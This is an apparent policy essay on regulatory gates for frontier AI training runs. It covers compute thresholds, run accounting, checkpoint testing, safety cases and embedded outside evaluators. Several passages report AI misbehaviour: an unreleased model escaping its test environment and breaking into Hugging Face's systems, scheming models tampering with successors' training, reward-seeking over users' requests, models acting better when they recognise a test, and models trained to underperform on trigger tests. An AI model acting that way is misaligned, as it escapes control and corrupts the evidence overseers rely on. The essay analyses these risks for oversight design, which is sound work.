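A government could start by requiring information from developers instead of taking the power to veto training runs. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements and powers to gather information, so that officials can build expertise without creating large barriers to innovation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research, with important changes reported within four business days. It argues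 that automated research could speed up progress too much for any fixed review cycle to keep up. Such reports wouldn't stop a dangerous run, but without them a regulator would struggle to know which runs to examine.

The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use are probably the best compromise among the current bills. By that stage the company has a model to test, and its staff don't yet rely on it. Deciding when internal use begins is difficult, because a checkpoint that can write useful code may be helping with research well before anyone calls the model finished.

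## Deciding which training runs must pass a gate

A developer trains many small models for every large one, and no regulator could review them all. DOE has the same problem with its buildings. It uses a project's estimated total cost alone, however rough the estimate, to decide whether the project enters the process and which official approves it.

A similar number for training runs would have to meet four conditions. The developer has to know it before the run starts, or the gate comes too late. A regulator has to be able to check it. It should rise with the danger of the model and keep doing so as training methods improve. Cost suits DOE partly because the gates exist to protect money, which cost measures directly. Nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a gate for training runs has to rely on an indirect measure.

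| Possible trigger | Known before the run? | Can a regulator check it? | Does it track danger? | Does it stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes for pretraining, less so for later training | Mostly, from records of chip use | Roughly, for large general models | Only with regular updates |
| Cost of the run | Yes, roughly | Yes, apart from disputes over accounting | Less well than compute | Partly, but a fixed sum buys more compute each year |
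| Size of the company | Yes | Yes, from its accounts | Loosely, though it covers risks outside the model | Longer than the others |
| Measured capability | No, except by testing earlier models | With difficulty, since there is no standard method | Best of the four | Yes, if the tests keep up |

### The compute thresholds in use

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must test it for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists dataset size and number of users among the criteria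 the Commission can use to designate other models as subject to the same rules. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and S. 2938, the Senate bill for a testing program inside DOE, both set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure, as did SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding singles out models above 10²⁶ FLOP as likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted to capture the generation after GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

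At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, DOE's three cost tiers would begin at about 2.7 × 10²⁵, 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run at California's threshold would cost about $190 million and need approval from the head of a program office. Grok 4 would fall just below the tier that needs the Deputy Secretary's approval.

The largest training runs are now well above both legal thresholds. In a survey that ends in mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only two of the 33 had numerical estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Grok 4 has since exceeded 10²⁶ too, and today's true totals must be higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging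 from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

In Epoch's middle projection, the number of models above 10²⁶ rises from 10 to 30 during 2026, so a gate there would have had about 20 new models to consider. A competent office could probably manage that, but it is far more than the handful of runs Belfield had in mind when he argued that risk assessments would add little work. Epoch also counts a model and its later versions as one model, so a regulator that reviewed each version separately would have more reviews to do.

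Regulators must also decide when a threshold starts to apply. The EU's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market, and the act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before then. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. Its main example is an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the commentary, Illinois's law lists development among its triggers, but the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment. A gate for training runs would have to apply to the planned total before training starts.

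### What a compute threshold misses

The link between compute and ability was strongest when nearly all compute went into pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan put pretraining's share at roughly 99 percent when lawmakers first proposed thresholds. By 2025, observers thought later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, took 10 to 20 percent. A rule can count those stages too, but it can't as easily account for the fact that an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one used for pretraining.

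OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly not have been covered by SB 1047, and Epoch thinks it was probably below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of ever larger pretraining runs. The publication Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep up with the growth of earlier GPT models.

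Computation after training is also a problem, because it can improve a model's results without changing its training compute. A reasoning model usually does better if it has longer to work on a question, and a user can run many copies at once or ask the same question repeatedly and keep the best answer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that such methods undermine laws based on pretraining scale, and that the EU would have to stretch the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" quite far to cover them.

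One answer is to set the threshold below the level of compute thought to be dangerous, as a safety margin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If a regulator thought that models became dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP, a 30-fold margin would put the threshold at about 3 × 10²⁵. But the lower threshold would also cover many models that nobody has reason to fear.

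Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability for much less computation. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, 10²⁴ to generate training data with it, and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small model on that data. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, so the small model's total is 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If the rule also counted the large model's own training, the total would be about fifty times the threshold.

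Counting every ancestor would cover almost any small model that learned from a large one, however harmless. It is also unclear where the counting should stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model produces a better design and the developer uses it to train a new model cheaply. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so most new models may soon have been developed with some help from a model above the threshold.

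Some dangerous models are small. Researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it generated tens of thousands, including known chemical warfare agents. To cover specialised models, Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. But it is difficult to verify how much of a model's data was biological, and some of these models need so little computation that no practical threshold would catch them.

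### Compute as a first filter

Compute still has a considerable advantage over the alternatives because developers have to plan it. They choose the size of the model and the amount of data before they reserve the chips, so they usually know the pretraining total more accurately than DOE knows the cost of a building at CD-0. A regulator can check the figure afterwards against records of chip use, though how to do that reliably is a large subject of its own. Outsiders can't easily check it. When Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on either side of California's threshold.

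*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using compute only to pick out models for further scrutiny. A high total doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it is an easily checked reason to test the model's abilities, which provides better evidence. Using compute to decide who must run the tests also avoids a bad incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan identify. If a developer came under regulation only after finding a dangerous ability, it would have a reason not to look for one.

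Capability tests make a poor trigger on their own. Evaluators have no standard method, small changes in a prompt can alter the score, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a review. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they can hardly prove that it lacks one. The model also doesn't exist yet when the regulator must decide whether its training run needs a review, though the regulator could test its predecessor instead. If the current model is already close to being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's next run deserves a review even if it uses less compute.

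Adding a cost threshold to a compute threshold is useful. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million. Epoch's growth rates for compute and cost imply that the price of a given amount of compute falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a run that costs $190 million today would cost less than $100 million in under two years. A cost test therefore spares smaller companies and limits the regulator's workload, but it does so by exempting models as capable as those it used to cover.

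The threshold would need revising, which is easier for DOE because the projects that drop below a raised limit put less money at risk. With AI, there would be reason to raise the threshold as more harmless models exceed it, but also to lower it as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years.

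Some researchers would adjust the figure for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they haven't agreed on how to calculate the adjustment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to make it possible to replace the metric as well as change the number, which seems wise given the example of o1-mini.

A regulator could also use more than one threshold, as DOE does. Under the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, developers of smaller models would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would have needed a permit before training. The lower tier would take developers little work and would keep the regulator informed about models just below the permit threshold.

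### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating the developer. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier, and that this group changes much more slowly than the models. Regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, because the safety of a financial product depends on how the firm behaves from day to day, whereas a pill doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory.

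They also argue that some of the worst risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmless separately. A rule about individual models could miss all of these risks. It would also have to define where one model ends and the next begins, which a rule about companies could avoid.

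A company could try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and the industry is so small that the split would be conspicuous. A more serious objection is that a company below the limit might build something dangerous once the necessary methods are cheap and widely known. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, but think the largest developers would still need special attention.

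The argument is strong for reporting but weaker for a run gate. Anthropic spent nearly ten times the sample limit on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, but a regulator who knows the company is covered still doesn't know which of its runs need approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. That is reasonable as a reporting duty, because a company in doubt can just send the report. It would be a poor way to decide which runs need permission, because a developer needs to know for certain whether starting a run is illegal.

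Criteria based on the developer and criteria based on the training run work better together. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP but applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Similarly, at DOE, a project's cost determines which approvals it needs, and a program office's record can determine who gives them. For AI, company size could determine who has to report their training plans, and compute, together with test results from earlier models, could determine which plans need approval.

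### What counts as one run

A DOE project has a fixed scope after CD-2, and leaving part of it for a later project counts as a baseline deviation. A model has no fixed list of parts, and its developer can pause training, resume it months later, or branch it by training copies of the same checkpoint in different directions.

Lawmakers have mostly responded by adding up the compute. The EU counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, and SB 53 counts retraining, as Huxiu notes. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) start a model's lifecycle at its large pretraining run and treat the provider's later training as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the change is significant, which the Commission generally presumes when the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Technology's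 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold, treating a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as a new covered model.

These rules guard against a developer that keeps adding to a model after approval. DOE has the opposite concern, that a project will claim success after dropping part of what it promised. An AI regulator would not object if a developer trained less than it had planned.

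A hypothetical example shows how compute is added up against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to estimate a model's compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the number of parameters, its adjustable values. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 27 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³), or 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

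| Stage | Compute added (10²⁵ FLOP) | Total (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| More reinforcement learning six months later | 1.0 | 10.5 |

The developer releases the model after 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, without needing approval. Halfway through the later training, the total passes the 10²⁶ threshold. If the rule counts all training, the developer needs approval before the later training begins, because it already knows the planned total exceeds the threshold. The model would never reach the threshold under a rule that counted only pretraining.

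The gate comes after more than 90 percent of the computation, and the reviewers can do nothing about the model that is already on sale. But they can test a finished model, which gives much better evidence than a forecast. They should also consider what the extension is for, because an extra 10²⁵ FLOP adds the same amount to the total whether it trains the model in polite conversation or in hacking.

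The result also depends on who does the training. If the developer had published the weights and another company had added the same 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute would have increased by about 11 percent. That is far below the one-third threshold in the EU's presumption, so the second company would normally not become the provider of a new model, even though the two finished models might be identical.

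Branches raise another difficulty. Suppose the developer instead makes two versions of the released model, one for programming and one for biology, and spends 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on each. Each version has a history of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, but the whole family has used 10.3 × 10²⁵, just over it. Each version's own history is the better guide to what it can do, since the other version's training did not affect it. But a regulator that looked only at separate histories could miss a large amount of related work that a developer had split between versions.

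People do split up activity to stay below thresholds. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on regulating frontier AI, compare compute limits to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to break large payments into smaller ones. DOE's rules on dividing projects give managers a similar incentive. The usual remedy is to add up related activity and require some reporting below the threshold. Regulators then need rules on whether to count, for example, failed experiments or work repeated after a crash. States could easily set different rules, so the same model might need approval in one state but not in another.

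A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by approving a ceiling on the total training computation for a model and everything descended from it. The developer could pause, branch or extend training, and would need new approval only to exceed the ceiling. This is closer to DOE's baseline, which limits a project's total cost but leaves it some freedom in how to spend the money. A ceiling would work less well for a model that keeps learning while customers use it, because the model would use up its allowance through ordinary operation and the regulator would have to decide how much of that computation counted as training.

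## What a review would examine, and who could carry it out

Most of DOE's reviews check whether a project will deliver what DOE promised, on time and within budget. If a project will handle enough radioactive material to be dangerous, DOE adds separate safety requirements for the facility. An AI company pays for its own overruns, so a regulator reviewing its training runs would care mainly about safety.

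### DOE's nuclear safety requirements

Federal regulations sort nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the effects of an accident could spread. An accident at a Category 1 facility could do significant harm outside the site. At a Category 2 facility the harm could spread across the site, and at a Category 3 facility it would stay close to the accident. Facilities below Category 3 need only a simpler hazard analysis, and the regulations don't cover accelerators.

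The head of the program office must by CD-0 appoint a safety basis approval authority, the official who will approve the project's safety documents. The Department of Energy then expects the safety analysis to develop along with the design.

| Gate | What a Category 1, 2 or 3 project must have | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | A safety strategy, and a report on the hazardous materials, the main hazards and the accidents the design must withstand | Whether any safety control is costly or complex enough to change the choice of alternative |
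| CD-2 | At least 90 percent of the design, and a preliminary safety analysis | Whether the safety documents are complete and reliable, and whether the team has the right safety experts |
| CD-4 | A final safety analysis, with limits and required actions for safe operation | Whether the facility and its operators are ready to start |

There is also a smaller gate between CD-1 and CD-2. When the preliminary design is complete, a team of experts chosen by DOE reviews the safety results to determine whether the final design should go ahead.

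The 90 percent rule belongs partly with the cost reviews, since DOE's stated reason for it is to base the baseline on a credible cost estimate and an achievable schedule. The rule also helps safety reviewers by giving them final drawings and clear criteria for testing each safety system.

### Whether cost or safety is the better model

DOE's safety requirements are a better model for AI than its cost reviews. A training run could finish on time, within budget and with the loss its developer forecast, and still produce a model that helps people make weapons. DOE's performance measures set a minimum the asset must reach, while an AI regulator would often want to set a maximum. A team doing a nuclear safety analysis must start from the harm an accident could do and show how the design prevents it.

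The comparison has some weaknesses, however. Nuclear engineers can list the materials in a building and calculate what a fire or an earthquake would release, but nobody can make a similar list of a model's abilities before training. Engineers can also learn much more about a building from finished drawings than about a model from a finished training plan.

Timing is a bigger problem. A nuclear facility poses no radiological hazard until somebody brings in radioactive material, a step DOE calls hot commissioning, so DOE can leave its readiness review until the end of construction. A model gains its abilities during the training run, on computers that may be connected to the company's other systems, so it can become hazardous before training ends. A readiness review for AI would have to begin during training and finish before staff start to use the model.

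DOE's safety reviews are also less independent than its cost reviews. The head of the program office, who usually wants the project built, appoints the official who approves the safety documents. The project director must agree with that official's evaluations, and also helps set the scope of the main technical review and choose its leader. The second cost estimator, by contrast, should come from outside the chain of command. The main check on the safety side is a chief of nuclear safety, a separate official who must agree before these projects can pass CD-2.

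An AI regulator should take its review questions from DOE's nuclear safety requirements and copy the independence rules used in DOE's cost reviews. Like DOE, it should also not let managers tailor the safety requirements. At DOE, even a program office whose record allows it to run most of its own reviews has to meet the nuclear safety requirements.

### What reviewers can establish before a run

Before a run, the main evidence about the future model is the developer's forecast. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows how accurate one can be. The company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted fairly accurately how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But OpenAI found other abilities hard to predict. For example, larger models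 had been getting worse at a test of whether they judged a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Programming performance may have been easier to predict than performance on other tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how well models of different sizes did at particular tasks. They found that scaling was predictable only 39 percent of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

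Forecasts for reinforcement learning are newer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments and were able to predict the outcome of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its earlier results. That is encouraging, but they mainly predicted scores on the kind of problem the model was being trained on, and a regulator would worry more about abilities that nobody had set out to train.

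On the published evidence, a regulator shouldn't refuse a run because of a capability forecast alone, although developers may now have better private forecasting methods. Belfield accepts that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

Reviewers could check the developer's forecast against an independent one, much as DOE uses independent cost estimates. A separate team could use the developer's results from small models to make its own prediction for a few dangerous abilities. If the two predictions were far apart, the reviewers would know that the forecast was unreliable and could ask for earlier tests during the run.

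Security is one of the easiest parts of a run to check, because standards already exist. Belfield cites a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of protection for model weights. In 2024, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Before the model exists, reviewers could also examine the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning to see whether a model could get a high score by cheating or by hiding what it was doing, although they may not spot every way to cheat.

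### Hazards before release

Reviewers who wait for a finished model will miss some of the most serious risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), gives several examples in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A scheming model might do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, perhaps by running somewhere without permission or by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders can't learn about those just by testing the model.

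An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. For the same reason, an equivalent of CD-4 would have come too late.

Reviewers can examine a model before its release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a month in early 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed. METR said the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

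### Testing checkpoints

Reviewers can test a checkpoint for these hazards while training continues. Evaluators usually give the checkpoint some extra training so it can follow instructions, then try to get its best performance on dangerous tasks.

Outsiders already test some checkpoints. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 that compared it with pre-release checkpoints. These tests helped inform release decisions but weren't conditions for continuing a training run.

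If approval depended on test results, a regulator would have to decide how often to test. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Ignoring that adjustment, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need tests at about 2.5 × 10²⁵, at 10²⁶ and at the end. Three-quarters of the computation would come after the second test. More frequent tests would give an earlier warning but cost more. The regulator could instead stop a run well before the model reached a dangerous level, but that would also stop some runs that would have been harmless.

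A checkpoint can also pass a test that a later one would fail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in earlier work with OpenAI, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Reviewers therefore need to see the model's reasoning and records of its ordinary use as well as its test scores.

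### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. The developer claims, for example, that the next model won't help an amateur build a biological weapon, then gives its reasons and the evidence for each. Belfield notes that nuclear operators must make such a case to build and run a power plant.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. The developer might show that the model isn't capable of the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. Before a run, a claim that the model won't be capable of the harm depends on the weak forecasts described above, while a claim about safeguards depends more on things reviewers can inspect, such as access controls and monitoring. A company that expects a large jump in ability should therefore base its case on safeguards and have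 them ready before the run starts.

The nearest existing example is part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, later updated its review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions.

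The review was serious and seems to have improved the report. But the argument was about models Anthropic had already trained. A developer seeking approval for a run would have to make the same kind of argument about a model nobody had tested.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators focus on trying to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This would suit a small team with little time, because the company would assemble most of the argument. But the company might make no claim about a danger it had overlooked. DOE tries to prevent this by requiring even low-hazard projects to identify all potential hazards before CD-1. An AI regulator could publish a list of hazards that every safety case had to cover.

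### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, it reaches the "High" level and needs safeguards before release. If it could create new ways to cause severe harm, it reaches the "Critical" level and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI says it will halt development of a "Critical" model until it has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. This is the clearest promise in the three policies to stop a run.

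The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch and, for automated research, also before large internal deployments. These reviews control how Google uses a model but don't determine whether a training run starts.

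In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with regular risk reports and a more limited commitment to delay development in some circumstances.

All three companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, so they normally have to test a model to know whether it has crossed one. They could use their policies to stop a run partway through, but the policies are less useful for deciding whether to start one. The companies also choose the tests, judge the results and can rewrite the rules. State laws require AI companies to have safety frameworks but mostly let them choose their own thresholds.

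### Possible reviewers

Government institutes could carry out the review. The American and British institutes test models that developers choose to give them, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. In its 2025 survey response, OpenAI said the institutes and private evaluators added another layer of validation. It reported their findings in its own documents where "possible and relevant". Early access of up to 30 days under the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary, so a developer can withhold a model from the government altogether.

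Private auditors could look at the whole company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors interview staff and examine how a company trains its models, allocates its compute, protects its data and makes decisions about safety. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first roughly matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to achieve the top two levels in practice. Some of the group work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea, but they are open about what auditors can't do yet.

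Some outside assessors have worked inside the companies since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace but could require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators include the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

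A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, and two other AI research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which are meant to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

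OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of assessors, but saw it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. A narrow scope isn't always a weakness, since Apollo's questions are close to those a reviewer would ask before approving a run. But a company that helps set the scope can leave out whatever it doesn't want examined.

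| Reviewer | Access | Publication | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models that developers volunteer | Developers may report the findings themselves | No |
| Auditors, as proposed | Company-wide, deeper at higher levels of assurance | Summary or redacted report for the public, full report for the board and sometimes regulators | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | By METR, with redactions | No |
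| Apollo at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within limits | By Apollo, with redactions and possible delays | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, for six weeks | By Transluce, with redactions and possible delays | No |

None of these reviewers can stop a training run, but a reviewer can be useful without a veto. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, is a small federal agency that Congress created in 1988 to examine DOE's nuclear weapons sites and publish recommendations. The Secretary of Energy can reject them but has to reply publicly. Reviewers at a Critical Decision also give advice, and an official decides. AI companies have let some reviewers in, but no outside official receives their findings and decides whether the run may continue.

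### Weaknesses of outside review

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies that build these models. DOE can find reviewers more easily because its laboratories build similar machines and have the same owner. It can ask specialists from one laboratory to review another's project, at the lending laboratory's expense. OpenAI could hardly ask Google's engineers to inspect its training methods, because the two companies compete. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that good access isn't enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pool their specialists and that the field set up an accreditation scheme. Both should help, but training enough people will take time.

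Reviewers may also be too close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

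METR's openness about its ties counts in its favour, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The company can also withdraw its permission, and that objection is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors get their authority from the law, so a bank can't remove them. The nuclear safety board has a similar legal basis. Congress could give AI evaluators a right of access without letting them veto a run.

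Auditors can also depend on a company for money. If the company pays its auditor, the auditor may hesitate to write a report that would lose it the client. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would require staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A regulator could go further by charging the developer a fee and assigning the reviewers itself, much as a DOE headquarters office picks and pays the outside experts.

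Companies need a chance to correct mistakes in a review. When reviewers find that a contractor's cost-tracking system breaks the rules, DOE's guide to project reviews sensibly lets the contractor comment on the facts in the draft but not reopen the overall conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same for AI audits.

The evidence about secrecy is more discouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable even on safety grounds, but readers can't check the conclusions without seeing the evidence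 for them.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted its work, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. These disclosures let readers judge how far to trust a report, and they make unnecessary redactions embarrassing.

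Outsiders with access can also correct the impression that a company gives the public. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is tiny, but it would have mattered to a regulator who had set a limit at a factor of two.

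A gate could work with less public information than this if the official making the decision had the full report. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator might then have to refuse a run without publicly explaining all its reasons, so a court or a congressional committee would need access to the same report.

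## How long a gate may take when hardware and methods change quickly

A careful review takes weeks or months, during which an AI developer's methods keep changing and its competitors keep advancing. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) sets no standard interval between Critical Decisions in its order, noting only that the time "will vary". DOE can usually wait, because a month's delay in one review matters little to a ten-year project, but a month is a third of a 90-day training run.

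### DOE's pace and AI's pace

Nearly all the figures for AI come from one research institute, Epoch AI. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers improvements in training methods. An Epoch employee gave the figure for run length in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*.

| What takes the time | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned schedules of eight DOE laboratory projects now under construction | About 5 to 12 years | GAO |
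| Longest normal wait for a meeting of DOE's advisory board | 3 months | U.S. Department of Energy |
| Building a gigawatt AI data centre | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
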